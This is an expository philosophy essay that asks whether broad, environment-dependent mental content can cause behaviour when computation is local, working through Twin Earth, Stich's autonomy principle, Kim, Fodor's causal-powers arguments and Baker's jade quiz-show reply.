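# Can broad content explain the behavior of a system that computes locally?

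## What are broad content and local computation?

The problem of broad content, in the philosophy of mind, concerns how thoughts can cause what people do. People explain one another's behavior by citing what they believe and want. The philosophy index PhilPapers illustrates the problem with a man who puts a bucket over a fire partly because he believes that the water in it has frozen. If he had believed that the water was steaming hot, he would have had no reason to do this. The belief seems to help cause the action because of its content. But on a popular view that content depends partly on the world around the man, whereas causes seem to work locally, through what is inside his head.

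The content of a mental state is what a person believes, hopes or fears in having it. Believing that it is raining and hoping that it is raining are different types of state with the same content. A vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a content, such as a pattern of firing neurons, a line of ink or a voltage in a circuit. The same content can have different vehicles, since "it is raining" means the same thing in chalk and in pencil. The same kind of vehicle can also carry different contents. For example, the letters g-i-f-t mean a present in English and poison in German.

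Content is broad, or "wide", if it depends partly on the thinker's physical or social environment or history, so that two people exactly alike on the inside could differ in it. Narrow content, if there is any, is content that such duplicates must share. Externalism is the view that at least some mental content is broad, and internalism denies it. A separate thesis, often called the extended mind, holds that some vehicles of mental content lie outside the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, this thesis is logically independent of externalism about content, and it plays no part in what follows.

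### Duplicates with different thoughts

The best-known argument for externalism was originally about words. In *Meaning and Reference*, the philosopher Putnam (1973) imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rain clouds is not H2O but a substance with a long chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell it from water, and the people of Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750, before chemists on either planet know what the liquid is made of, a man named Oscar lives on Earth and his exact counterpart lives on Twin Earth, alike in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. When Oscar says "water" he refers to H2O, but his twin refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine what his words refer to. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the point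 to thoughts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. Oscar's belief that water quenches thirst is true only if H2O quenches thirst, while his twin's belief is true only if XYZ does.

The Oscars cannot be exact duplicates, because the human body is about 60% water. This matters little to the argument, because Putnam had a second case that requires no difference in what people's bodies are made of. In that case, Twin Earth's "aluminum" pots are made of molybdenum.

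Burge's own case keeps the chemistry fixed and varies the community. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same patient with the same physical history from birth, hearing the same word forms at the same times, in a community where doctors, dictionary makers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. There, the patient's use of the word is correct. Burge argues that nobody in this second community means arthritis by "arthritis", so the patient has no way of acquiring the notion and has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says he has "arthritis" in his thigh, he expresses some other belief. His beliefs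 differ between the two situations only because the people around him use the word differently.

Not everyone accepts these verdicts. Tim Crane has argued that the patient has the same concept in both communities, the broader one that covers thighs, and just uses the wrong word for it in the first community. Burge's side can reply that the patient readily accepts the doctor's correction, which would be odd if the patient had meant something else all along. Paul Boghossian raises the case of Dry Earth, where duplicates of us share the illusion that a clear liquid runs from their taps. He thinks externalists can say nothing plausible about the content of those people's "water" thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, a 2009 PhilPapers poll found that 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned toward externalism, 20% favored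 internalism, and 29% gave some other answer. The poll is old, but it suggests that externalism is disputed. Anyone who rejects externalism altogether has no problem of broad content to solve. Others accept the verdicts about ordinary belief reports but deny that they bear on psychology. Carruthers, for example, argues in *Content for psychology* that psychological explanation needs only the narrow content that the twins share.

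### What broad content fails to depend on

The kind of dependence at issue is called supervenience. Properties of one kind, A, supervene on properties of another kind, B, when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. Egan reports in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that Burge takes his thought experiments to show that the content of beliefs and desires does not supervene on the individual subject's properties, when those properties are described without mentioning content.

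A system's local state is its intrinsic physical or formal condition at a time, which it would keep if moved to different surroundings. This is stricter than the loose sense of "state" that Putnam describes in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'*, in which anything true of a person at a time is a state of that person, even being a thousand miles from Paris. Broad content is content that does not supervene on local state, meaning that two systems in the same local state can differ in broad content.

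Many ordinary properties also depend on outside causes. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a perfect replica made by a surgeon with a needle would not be a mosquito bite. Donald Davidson used sunburn to head off a misreading of externalism, since sunburn depends on the sun but is located on the skin. Likewise, a belief can be in the head even though it depends on lakes and rain to be a belief about *water*.

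Externalism still allows thoughts to depend on the physical world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* distinguishes two claims about this dependence. Global supervenience says that if two possible worlds are exactly alike physically, they are exactly alike mentally. Local supervenience says that if two individuals differ mentally, they differ physically. An externalist can accept the global claim, because an Earth with H2O and a Twin Earth with XYZ differ physically. For an externalist, the local claim is false if "physically" covers only intrinsic features. As Jaegwon Kim pointed out, it can be true if relational features also count, such as being causally connected to stuff made of H2O. Broad content therefore supervenes on the brain together with a good part of the brain's surroundings and past.

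It remains an open question how much content is broad. Chalmers, in *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, calls an expression Twin-Earthable if a speaker could use it, without deferring to other people's usage, while a twin's corresponding use picks out something different. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" is not. The problem of causation arises as long as some of the contents people cite to explain behavior are broad, and thoughts about water are common enough for that.

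### Steps that depend only on what is inside

The other half of the problem is a claim about how brains and computers get from one moment to the next. A computation is local when the system's present state and present input fix its next state and its output. Computer scientists write this as a transition function, usually with the Greek letter δ:

δ(state now, input now) = (next state, output now)

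or, with a subscript for the time step,

δ(sₜ, iₜ) = (sₜ₊₁, oₜ)

What the system does at each step depends only on the two items in the brackets on the left, its present state and its present input. The past affects the step only through the present state, and the environment affects it only through the present input. If the machinery is noisy, as brains are, a probability for each possible result replaces the single result on the right. The computation is still local, because nothing besides the state and the input changes those probabilities.

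A small machine shows how this interacts with externalism. Suppose a controller runs a pump with a retractable probe. It has one register, a memory cell that holds 0 or 1. A liquid sensor in a nearby pool sets the register to 1 when liquid touches the sensor, and the register returns to 0 when contact ends. A float switch in the tank signals when the tank is low. The controller's only rule is to extend the probe if the register is 1 and the tank is low. Otherwise a spring keeps the probe in. The controller's state is the value of the register, its input is the pair of signals from the sensor and the switch, and its output is the movement of the probe.

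| Register now | Sensor signal | Tank-low signal | Register next | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays in |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | stays in |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | stays in |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays in |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays in |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | extends |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | stays in |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | extends |

The sensor's signal takes one step to reach the register, so the probe stays in on the fourth line even though liquid is present and the tank is low.

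Suppose engineers on Earth install one copy of the controller beside a pool to find water, and their counterparts on Twin Earth install an identical copy beside the matching pool to find what they call "water". Both registers start at 0. Liquid touches both sensors, and both registers go to 1. Both tanks run low, and at the next step both probes extend. The machines will keep matching for as long as their inputs match, because the current state and input determine the next state. The table is complete for each machine, and neither "H2O" nor "XYZ" occurs in it.

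On an externalist view, the two registers still differ in content. When the Earth register is 1, it represents that there is water (H2O) at the sensor; when the Twin Earth register is 1, it represents that there is XYZ there. Two families of theory would support this. On the causal-informational approach of Fred Dretske and Robert Stalnaker, an internal state's content comes from what the state depends on in normal or ideal conditions, and the liquid normally present is H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. On the teleological approach of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, a state's content comes from the function that design or evolution gave it, and the two sets of engineers were trying to detect different liquids.

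The difference is easiest to see in what counts as a mistake. If someone carried a flask of XYZ to Earth and poured it over the sensor, the register would go to 1 wrongly, though the same liquid would set it to 1 correctly on Twin Earth. The philosopher Dennett made this point with a coin detector from an American soft-drink machine. When the detector is moved to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas that match US quarters in weight, size and material, it still goes into the same physical state for the same coins, but different responses count as errors.

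The example depends on describing inputs and outputs in local terms. The input is a signal of 1 at the sensor's terminal. If one table instead listed the input as "H2O arrives" and the other as "XYZ arrives", the tables would differ, though the circuits would respond to the same signals as before. The output is a movement. One probe ends up in water and the other in XYZ, and philosophers dispute whether that makes the movements two kinds of behavior.

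### Does so simple a device have content at all?

Some philosophers would deny that the controller's register stands for water. Davidson held that a creature can think only if it interacts with a second creature and with an environment the two share, and the controller has no second creature to interact with. Others would grant that the register stands for water, but only in the way that a red light stands for "stop", because people set it up and read it that way. A more specific worry is that the register responds to any liquid of roughly the right sort, so its content might be just "liquid here", which the twins would share. The functions the engineers intended count against that reading, but an externalist who doesn't appeal to designers would need another reason to reject it.

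The controller can still illustrate a structure in which two systems have the same local states, transition function and movements but are assigned different contents because of where they are. Externalists say that the two Oscars have this structure, provided that each step in their brains also depends on local conditions. A brain has far more states than one register, but adding states does not give a step access to anything beyond the present state and input. A reader who thinks the controller has no content can treat its contents as stipulated, and substitute the Oscars whenever it matters that someone is really thinking. However, the controller has no reasons for what it does and never learned its rule, so a reply that depends on reasons or learning will need a richer system.

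### Three ways for a property to matter

The transition table does not include the content of the register, and the case against broad content starts from this fact. But "content makes no difference" can mean at least three things, and arguments often switch from one meaning to another.

Causal efficacy is the strongest. A property has it if it is causally responsible for an effect. When a hot iron scorches a shirt, the temperature of the plate is causally responsible for the scorch, while the fact that the iron belongs to a hotel is not.

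Causal relevance is a weaker condition. A property is causally relevant if it matters to whether or how an effect comes about, whether or not it produces the effect itself. Suppose the wind blows a garden gate open. The gate's being unlatched does none of the pushing, but it is causally relevant because the gate would have stayed shut if someone had latched it.

A property is explanatorily relevant to an effect if it is part of a correct explanation of that effect, whether or not the explanation is causal. For example, a card player who tries to deal thirteen cards equally among four people always has one left over because four does not divide thirteen. That is a fact of arithmetic, and it exerts no force on the cards.

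In the controller, the voltage that makes the register a 1 is a good candidate for causal efficacy because it drives the circuit that releases the probe. The register's being about water does not drive the circuit, or at least nothing in the transition table lets it. We need a further argument to decide whether being about water is causally relevant to the probe's movement, or belongs in a correct explanation of it, because the gate's latch and the arithmetic of thirteen cards both matter without pushing anything.

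## Why think broad content cannot cause behavior?

Externalism and the local steps of a computation together yield an argument that broad content does no work in producing what a person or a machine does. In numbered steps:

1. A system's local state and its present input together cause its behavior.
2. So internal duplicates that receive the same input behave alike.
3. Internal duplicates can differ in the broad content of their states.
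4. So a difference in broad content, with local state and input held fixed, makes no difference to behavior.
5. A property causes behavior only if it can make a difference with local state and input held fixed.
6. So broad content does not cause behavior.

Step 1 applies the idea of local computation to brains and machines, and step 3 is externalism. In a noisy system, "behave alike" in step 2 means that the duplicates have the same probability of each movement. Step 4 concerns only comparisons in which the local state stays the same, so the argument needs step 5 to reach a claim about causes.

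The two pump controllers satisfy the first four steps, since their probes move alike although their registers differ in content. If someone swaps the controllers overnight, then on the teleological view the one from Twin Earth still has the function of detecting XYZ, at least until the engineers on Earth adopt it for their own purpose. Its register now goes to 1 in the presence of H2O, and so represents XYZ where there is none. The register's content has gone from true to false, but when the tank runs low the probe still extends when the old one would have, and the pump works as before.

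A similar story about people, the replacement argument, is associated with the philosopher Stephen Stich. Kidnappers take a man from his bed and leave an exact replica in his place. The replica gets up, goes to work and says whatever the man would have said. He has never met the man's wife or seen the man's office, so on an externalist view many of his thoughts differ in content from the man's. But he behaves just as the man would have, so if psychology aims to explain behavior, whatever the man has that the replica lacks seems irrelevant to psychology.

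### The principle behind the argument

Stich (1978) gave the best-known early version of the argument in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*. His principle of psychological autonomy holds that the properties used in an explanatory psychological theory must supervene on the organism's current, internal physical properties. This rules out properties that depend on the organism's history or surroundings.

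Stich supports the principle with an example about knowledge. Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, because he believes it. If the person who told him had only been guessing, Jones would not have known it, but he would have given the same answer. Stich concludes that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant". Likewise, a person who remembers an event and a person who only seems to remember it will act the same way.

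He then argues that a great many beliefs are excluded too. His test is that if your belief is true and mine is false, they are different beliefs. In 1700, a man on Earth hears from a source he trusts that lizards dissolve in water. His duplicate on a planet with XYZ hears the same words. No lizard dissolves in H2O, but some lizards do dissolve in XYZ, so the first man's belief is false and the second man's is true. The beliefs therefore differ, although the men are physically identical. If the autonomy principle is right, the belief that lizards dissolve in water cannot appear in a psychological theory that explains why the man on Earth puts a lizard in a bucket.

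Stich constructs parallel cases for beliefs about other people, oneself, and one's place and time. For example, he believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. A replica of him made a minute ago has a matching belief, which is false because the replica has never tasted any wine. In an appendix, Stich concedes that if Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, it is natural to say that they have the same belief, though at most one of them is right. Someone could say the same about Stich and his replica. This reply works less well against the lizard case because, if we accept Putnam's verdict, the two men's words refer to different liquids.

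The principle itself had less support. Stich reported that he had yet to find a psychologist who did not think it obviously true. But some of them also favored the belief-desire explanations that conflict with it, and none had noticed the conflict, so their agreement is weak evidence. When Stich (2011) restated the argument in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, he acknowledged that he had offered little support for the principle because he thought it obvious.

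### Why the cause should be inside

Jaegwon Kim argues in *Psychophysical Supervenience* (1982) that causes and effects must be connected without gaps in space and time, so the immediate cause of a piece of behavior must lie inside the organism. If a psychological state depends on more than what is inside the organism now, as remembering depends on past events, Kim looks for an "internal core" that could have the same effects on behavior. The core of remembering is seeming to remember, and the core of knowing is believing.

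Kim describes a man who knows that turning a knob will light a burner, wants it lit, and turns the knob. A man who merely believed this would turn the knob too. Whether the burner lights depends on whether the belief is true, but Kim holds that psychology has to explain only the turning of the knob, which is a basic action, one of the bodily movements we can make at will. He applies the same restriction to a replica who signs a check. The replica's hand moves just as Kim's would, but the replica has no bank account and no mortgage, so he is not paying off a mortgage. Kim says that psychology need explain only the hand's movement.

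Kim aimed this argument at states like remembering, seeing a tree, or thinking of Vienna. He treated general beliefs, such as the belief that ghosts are malevolent, as internal, though externalists now count some general beliefs as broad. His reasoning about immediate causes still extends to Oscar's thoughts about water if externalism is true of them.

Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that the mind is a kind of computer, reached a similar position in 1980 by a different route. His formality condition holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols in the head, and that these operations depend only on the symbols' form, or syntax. For example, a program that derives "P" from "P and Q" copies whatever stands to the left of "and", whether P is about water or XYZ. So if Oscar and his twin have symbols of the same form, their thinking will go through the same steps.

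Fodor drew from this a recommendation about method, which he called methodological solipsism. A solipsist believes that nothing exists outside his own mind. Fodor had no such doubts about lakes, but he thought that psychologists should describe mental processes without mentioning what the symbols refer to. He opposed what he called a naturalistic psychology, whose laws would mention broad semantic properties. His argument depends on the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. Kim's does not, and would apply to a brain that contained no symbols at all. (The formality condition also leads to a different worry, that a computation cannot respond to meaning of any kind, narrow or broad.)

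Even some defenders of content accept part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, Dretske grants that when a mental event sets off a bodily movement, it does so solely because of its intrinsic makeup. The article illustrates the idea with a soprano who shatters a glass by singing the word "shatter". The pitch of the note breaks the glass, whatever the word means.

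### A different argument, from physical causes

The argument from duplicates is easy to confuse with the exclusion argument, which Kim also developed. The exclusion argument has three premises. The first, which the encyclopedia calls Completeness, is that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The second is that physical effects do not systematically have two separate sufficient causes, as a man's death does if two bullets hit his heart at once. The third is that mental properties are not identical to physical properties, because many different physical states could realize the same mental one. An octopus and a human might both be in pain although their nervous systems differ. Whenever pain seems to make someone groan, some physical state of the body is already enough to produce the groan, so according to the argument the pain does not cause it.

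This argument does not depend on the environment, so it threatens to rule out causation by any property that different physical states can realize, including properties in biology and geology. One such property is the controller's register holding a 1. Engineers could have stored the 1 as a voltage, a magnetized spot or a closed relay, so holding a 1 is not the same property as having a particular voltage. But the particular voltage in this register is enough to release the probe, so holding a 1 seems to play no part in causing the release. The argument from duplicates applies only to the register's being about water, because both controllers have the 1.

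A reply to the exclusion argument can therefore leave the argument from duplicates unanswered. Sydney Shoemaker, for example, argues that the causal powers of a mental property are some of the powers of the physical property that realizes it. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, Gus and his foot both cause her discomfort, and they don't compete as causes, because the foot is part of Gus. On Shoemaker's view, the same is true of pain and its physical realizer. This works if the state of the nervous system is enough for pain. But Oscar's local state is not enough for a thought about water, since his twin is in the same state and has no such thought. We would have to count Oscar's surroundings and history as part of what realizes his thought, and then explain what they contribute to the movement of his arm, which is the question the argument from duplicates raised.

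If externalism were false and all content were narrow, duplicates would never differ in content, so the argument from duplicates would fail at step 3. The exclusion argument would still apply to content, just as it applies to pain, because different physical states could presumably realize the same narrow content. In an abstract listed by PhilArchive, Stephen Yablo distinguishes the two threats to mental causes as one "from below" and another "from within".

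Some philosophers hope to answer both arguments at once. In *Mental Causation, Intentional Action and Explanatory Practice*, Hyun Chul Kim (2008), who is not the Kim of the exclusion argument, traces both problems to Davidson's principle that causes and effects always fall under strict laws. He rejects the principle and thinks that solving the problem of externalism helps to solve the problem of exclusion. But neither argument, as set out above, mentions strict laws. Someone who rejects Davidson's principle can still accept that behavior has local causes and that physical causes are sufficient for physical effects, which is enough to start both arguments.

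### What would be lost

Stich describes Jones watching a lottery draw on television, then jumping up and rushing to the phone because he believes he has won and wants to collect his winnings. If broad content does not cause behavior, Jones's behavior is caused at most by something he shares with a replica who never bought a ticket. The ordinary explanation cites a belief about Jones and this lottery, but the fact that the belief is about them would not be a cause of what he does.

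The question also matters for agency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* contrasts an involuntary blink with a wink meant to catch someone's attention. On the usual view, the wink is an action because an intention directly causes it, and people hold one another responsible for what they do intentionally. If the contents of our intentions never affected our movements, we would seem to be onlookers to what our own bodies do. This worry is weaker for philosophers who deny that explanations by reasons are causal. It is also weaker if narrow content exists and can cause behavior in the way that broad content cannot.

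Stich and Fodor disagreed about how bad the result would be for a science of the mind. Fodor wrote that if commonsense belief-desire psychology collapsed, it would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". Stich had long suspected that everyday talk of content depended too much on context and on the observer to belong in serious science, so he welcomed an argument for keeping it out. But he concluded only that many ordinary belief properties cannot appear in psychological laws if the autonomy principle is true, which does not rule out all laws about beliefs and desires. The argument may not apply to some beliefs at all. If Chalmers is right that "zero" is not Twin-Earthable, for example, beliefs about zero need not differ between duplicates.

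### Steps that can be denied

One can resist the argument in at least four places without rejecting externalism. Step 2 depends on what counts as behavior. If behavior means bodily movement, Oscar and his twin behave alike when each raises a glass. But Oscar drinks water and his twin drinks XYZ. Anyone who counts these as different kinds of behavior can deny that duplicates behave alike, and can say that the fact that Oscar's belief is about water helps explain why he drinks water. Kim's restriction to basic actions is meant to block this reply, so a defender of broad content needs a reason why psychology should explain more than basic actions.

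Another assumption is that a cause of behavior must act at the time of the behavior. The immediate cause Kim describes is inside the organism, but immediate causes are not the only causes. When the tank runs low, the float switch sets off the pump's controller. The engineer who wired the switch to the probe last year is also a cause of the probe's movement. If what a brain state was about in the past helps to explain why it now produces this movement rather than another, then broad content could be a cause even though the trigger is local.

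Step 5 assumes that duplicates are the right comparison. We could ask instead what Oscar would have done without his belief about water. Perhaps he would have thought the glass held gin and left it alone. His behavior does vary with the content of his belief in this comparison, but his brain would have been in a different state too, so the local state is not held fixed. Anyone who prefers to compare duplicates has to explain why only a difference between people with identical brains can reveal a cause. Fodor later tried to do this with tests for when two states have the same causal powers. According to Owens, in *Content, Causation, and Psychophysical Supervenience*, Fodor reasoned that a theoretical psychology gives causal explanations, and so must classify mental states in a way that supervenes on the physical. Yet Fodor seemed to grant that the states cited in everyday explanations do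 not supervene in this way, and Owens uses this concession against Fodor's argument. If everyday explanations are also causal, it is hard to see why a causal explanation should require supervenience.

Finally, we could accept that broad content is not causally efficacious, in that it does not produce the movement, but deny that this makes it irrelevant. Its irrelevance would follow only if nothing could matter to a movement without producing it, and the unlatched garden gate is a counterexample to that assumption.

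## Can a relation to the environment change a state's causal powers?

Broad content is a relational property, one that a thing has because of its relation to other things, as a woman is an aunt because her brother or sister has had a child. The argument from duplicates assumes that such a property causes behavior only if it can make a difference while local state and input are held fixed. This assumption would be hard to defend if it ruled out every relational property as a cause, because scientists often classify things by their relations. So anyone who uses the argument needs to explain why broad content in particular can't cause behavior.

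Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987), and again in "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content" (1991), that thoughts which differ only in broad content have the same causal powers. A thing's causal powers are the effects it can have in one situation or another, and Fodor held that sciences sort things by these powers.

### A coin and a planet

In Fodor's best-known example, which Egan examines, every particle in the universe is an H-particle while Fodor's dime lies heads up and a T-particle while it lies tails up. Fodor can change every particle's type by turning over the dime. He thought it would be "mad" for physicists to use these types, because whether something is an H-particle makes no difference to what it can do. He thought it equally misguided for psychologists to classify Oscar's thoughts and his twin's differently because their lakes contain different liquids.

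Fodor accepted that relational properties can be useful to science, and the H-particle example does not show otherwise. A chunk of rock is a planet only if it orbits a star, so an exact copy drifting elsewhere is not a planet. Astronomers use the category anyway, with Fodor's approval, because whether a rock is a planet affects its path and therefore what it can collide with. Egan objects to H-particles for a different reason, which is that the new types explain nothing that ordinary particle physics doesn't already explain. If classifying thoughts by their broad content also adds no explanation, psychologists should stop doing it, but she thinks nobody could establish from general principles alone that it adds none.

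Fodor proposed the cross-context test to decide when two things have the same causal powers. The test compares their effects in the same circumstances. If one person lifts a loose chair and another fails to lift a chair nailed to the floor, we learn nothing about who is stronger. Two people's biceps have the same causal powers if, in any given circumstances, they could lift the same things. When Oscar asks for "water" on Earth he gets H2O, and his twin on Twin Earth gets XYZ. But if Oscar asked on Twin Earth, he would get XYZ too. So the test seems to give the two men's thoughts the same causal powers.

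Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, showed that being a planet makes no difference to causal powers either, which is the opposite of what Fodor wanted. She imagines a planet and an exact copy of it that is not a planet, because it moves in an ellipse only temporarily and only because of how matter is distributed in the universe. If someone swapped them, the copy would orbit the planet's star and do everything the planet had done. The copy would also have orbited the star if it had interacted with everything the planet interacted with, since gravity is an interaction.

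Baker argues that Fodor held three claims that cannot all be true: causal powers supervene on local microstructure, being a planet makes a difference to causal powers, and two rocks with the same microstructure could differ in whether they are planets. Baker would give up the first. When she put an earlier version of this argument to Fodor, he denied the inconsistency but did not tell her which claim he rejected.

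Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, traces the error in Fodor's argument to an overgeneralization. Fodor gave reasons for thinking that the relational properties in Putnam's and Burge's thought experiments do not affect causal powers. He then concluded that the causal powers of mental states supervene on neural structure, which would follow only if no relational property of a mental state affected its causal powers.

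### What scientific classification can show

Burge made a broader case against Fodor's test in *Individuation and Causation in Psychology* (1989) and in later work. He imagines two organs that are exactly alike inside, but one pumps blood and the other pumps digestive waste. If a surgeon switched them, each would do the other's job, so on Fodor's test they have the same causal powers and belong to one biological kind. Burge thinks this gets biology wrong, because biologists care about how an organ is related to its normal environment. Biology and psychology are special sciences, meaning that they deal with a limited range of things, and he says that treating the normal environment as one context among many is "an assimilation of the special sciences to physics".

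Burge's example is a good reason to reject the idea that sciences must ignore relations. *Against A Priori Arguments for Individualism* (1993) similarly argues that no appeal to the general nature of science, properties or causation can show that psychology must ignore whatever duplicates don't share. But the example does less to show that broad content causes anything. A heart's muscle produces the squeeze that moves blood through it, just as the other organ's muscle produces its squeeze. Biologists may have excellent reasons to call only one of the organs a heart, which would make the category explanatorily relevant without making it causally efficacious. Crawford complains that Burge never argues directly that the contents in the Twin Earth and arthritis cases affect causal powers, which was the point in dispute. *Burge on Mental Causation* (Delić 2019) makes a related complaint about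 another of Burge's articles, that its analysis of how scientists classify and explain needs an account of mental causation to support it.

Other externalists think everyday examples of causes show that relational properties can be causally efficacious. Newman defends the contrary intuition, that only intrinsic properties can be, in *Causal efficacy and externalist mental content* (2002). In *The Burning Barn Fallacy in Defenses of Externalist Mental Content* (2006), Newman argues that the examples show this only if one accepts a bad principle about what is enough for efficacy. A case that fits the name would be a barn that burns down because a lantern stood too close to the hay. The flame's heat did the burning, and the lantern's closeness, which is a relation, allowed the heat to reach the hay. The fire depended on that closeness, but dependence is not enough for efficacy. If it were, a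 gate's being unlatched would help to push it open.

Newman's own proposal is harder to accept. He says that a property cannot be efficacious for an effect if something has it in virtue of another property that is already enough for the effect, other things being equal. This seems to exclude the pump controller register's being about water, since the register is about water partly in virtue of holding a 1, and the 1 is enough to extend the probe when the tank is low. But the register holds a 1 in virtue of its voltage, so the condition would exclude the 1 as well, and we would be back with the exclusion argument. Anyone who thinks that computational states cause things has a reason to reject the condition as it stands.

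Newman's warning against easy examples applies to the planet example. Being a planet goes along with a force that acts on the rock now, since the star's gravity bends its path at every moment, but the water that Oscar drank as a child exerts no force on his neurons today. So a critic could agree that being a planet affects a rock's path and still deny that broad content affects what Oscar does.

### The modal argument

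By 1991, Fodor had conceded that the cross-context test does not dispose of broad content. Wherever Oscar is, his request is a request for water, and wherever his twin is, his request is a request for XYZ. Their behavior therefore differs in at least one respect in every context. Fodor needed a reason to discount this difference, and he looked for it in the way the difference in behavior is connected to the difference in thought. As Baker sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

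1. Take two causes, C1 and C2, and their effects, E1 and E2. C1 has the property CP1 where C2 has CP2, and E1 has the property EP1 where E2 has EP2.
2. The difference between the causes is responsible for the difference between the effects if C1 with CP2 would have had an effect with EP2, and C2 with CP1 would have had an effect with EP1.
3. It counts as a difference in causal power only if it is not a conceptual truth that causes which differ in this way have effects which differ in that way.
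4. Oscar thinks about water and drills for water, while his twin thinks about XYZ and drills for XYZ. These cases fit steps 1 and 2.
5. But it is a conceptual truth that thoughts which differ in this way lead to drillings which differ in that way.
6. So the difference between water-thoughts and XYZ-thoughts is not a difference in causal power in virtue of its responsibility for the difference between the drillings.

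Step 3 is Fodor's no-conceptual-connection condition. A conceptual truth is one that holds because of the concepts involved, such as that bachelors are unmarried. Step 5 is plausible because a hole counts as a drilling for water, rather than for oil, if the person who drilled it was looking for water. We can know this without investigating drillers. By contrast, astronomers had to discover that planets move in ellipses, so being a planet meets Fodor's condition.

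The condition also explains what is wrong with a defense of H-particles that Fodor considered in 1987. The defense is that H-particles have a causal power T-particles lack, the power to take part in H-particle interactions. H-particles do take part in these interactions, but only because an H-particle interaction is an interaction between H-particles.

Stich found a way around the condition by redescribing the thoughts. Suppose water is President Bush's favorite drink. Then thoughts about Bush's favorite drink lead to water-drillings, and thoughts about XYZ lead to XYZ-drillings, but this is no longer a conceptual truth, because Bush might have preferred something else. So the condition does not rule out a difference in causal power between these thoughts, although only our description of them has changed.

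Fodor's amendment requires that a second kind of statement also not be a conceptual truth. Let B be any property that water-behaviors have, such as being concerned with Bush's favorite drink. Then if Oscar's thoughts are water-thoughts, his behaviors have B. This is true whatever Bush likes to drink, because water-thoughts lead to water-behaviors by definition and water-behaviors have B by assumption. Fodor contrasts this with a case in which thinking about topology causes headaches. If headaches are painful, then someone who thinks about topology will be in a painful state. That is true only if thinking about topology does cause headaches, and in another possible world it doesn't. So thoughts about topology can have the causal power to produce pain, but Oscar's water-thoughts get no causal power from the fact that his behaviors concern Bush's favorite drink.

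Fodor never wrote out the amended condition in full, so Baker had to assemble it from his remarks. Christensen's *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) argues that Fodor interprets the condition inconsistently in his argument, and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he claims for it.

Whether a property counts as a causal power depends on how we describe the effect. Being a planet passes if the effect is moving in an ellipse, but fails if we describe the same movement as "planetary motion", because the connection is then conceptual. Yet the planet pulls on its moons however we describe its motion. Fodor allowed for this by saying that a property might fail to be a causal power with respect to one effect and still be one with respect to another. Water-thoughts fail with respect to water-drillings, but a defender of broad content can look for another effect that depends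 on content and has no conceptual connection with it.

### A winning answer

Baker replies to Fodor by trying to find such an effect. In English, "jade" applies to two similar-looking minerals, nephrite and the much more valuable jadeite. Baker imagines another community where people use the same-sounding word only for jadeite and call nephrite something else. A lives in the English-speaking community and B in the other one. They are physical duplicates, and neither knows that there are two kinds of stone. A's thoughts about what she calls "jade" are about jadeite or nephrite, but B's corresponding thoughts are only about jadeite.

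Both women appear on quiz shows that look and sound exactly alike. For the grand prize, each has to identify a green stone, which is nephrite in both studios. Each says, "The stone is jade." In A's community, nephrite is a kind of jade, so she wins. In B's community it isn't, so she loses. They stop being duplicates when A hears applause and B hears groans. A can now afford to retire, and B goes back to a dreary job.

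The case fits Fodor's schema. A's belief is true if the stone is jadeite or nephrite, while B's is true only if it is jadeite. Both beliefs lead to the same sounds, but A's answer wins and B's loses. If A's belief had had B's truth condition, her answer would have lost. But it is not a conceptual truth that people with A's belief give winning answers, since A would have won nothing by giving the same answer to the same question on the street. Baker concludes that a difference in broad content, with no difference in the brain, can satisfy Fodor's condition.

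Baker considers the objection that psychologists have no interest in winning answers. She replies that a psychologist might well be interested, for example when treating a child who seems to know the right answers but gives wrong ones. She adds that it wouldn't matter if they weren't, since Fodor's condition is supposed to be a general one about causal powers.

A more serious problem is whether winning is a property of what A does or of how other people receive it. Baker separates two meanings of "winning answer". In one, an answer wins just by being correct, whether or not anyone notices, so A's answer would still win if someone switched her with B before the show. By "jade" she means either stone, so she is right about the nephrite. But the judges in B's community would take her to mean jadeite, and she would go home with nothing, while B would give a wrong answer in A's studio and collect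 the prize. Baker accepts this, and insists that the two answers differ even if nobody realizes it. But winning in this sense makes no difference to what happens next, because the applause and the prize depend on the language of the studio.

Alternatively, an answer might win only if the judges accept it. Baker then moves the contestants to a Quiz Show Olympics, where competent translators work out what each contestant means. A wins and B loses in front of the same judges. This would satisfy the loosest reading of Fodor's cross-context test, on which two things differ in causal powers if there is any context where one has an effect that the other doesn't.

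The translators cannot hear any difference between A and B, however, so they must learn where each contestant comes from in some other way. Baker thinks it would be arbitrary to keep this from them, since everyone at the Olympics knows the competitors' nationalities, and that seems fair. But if the judges learn A's nationality from a registration list, her upbringing leads to her prize through the list and not through her belief, even though it also gives that belief its content.

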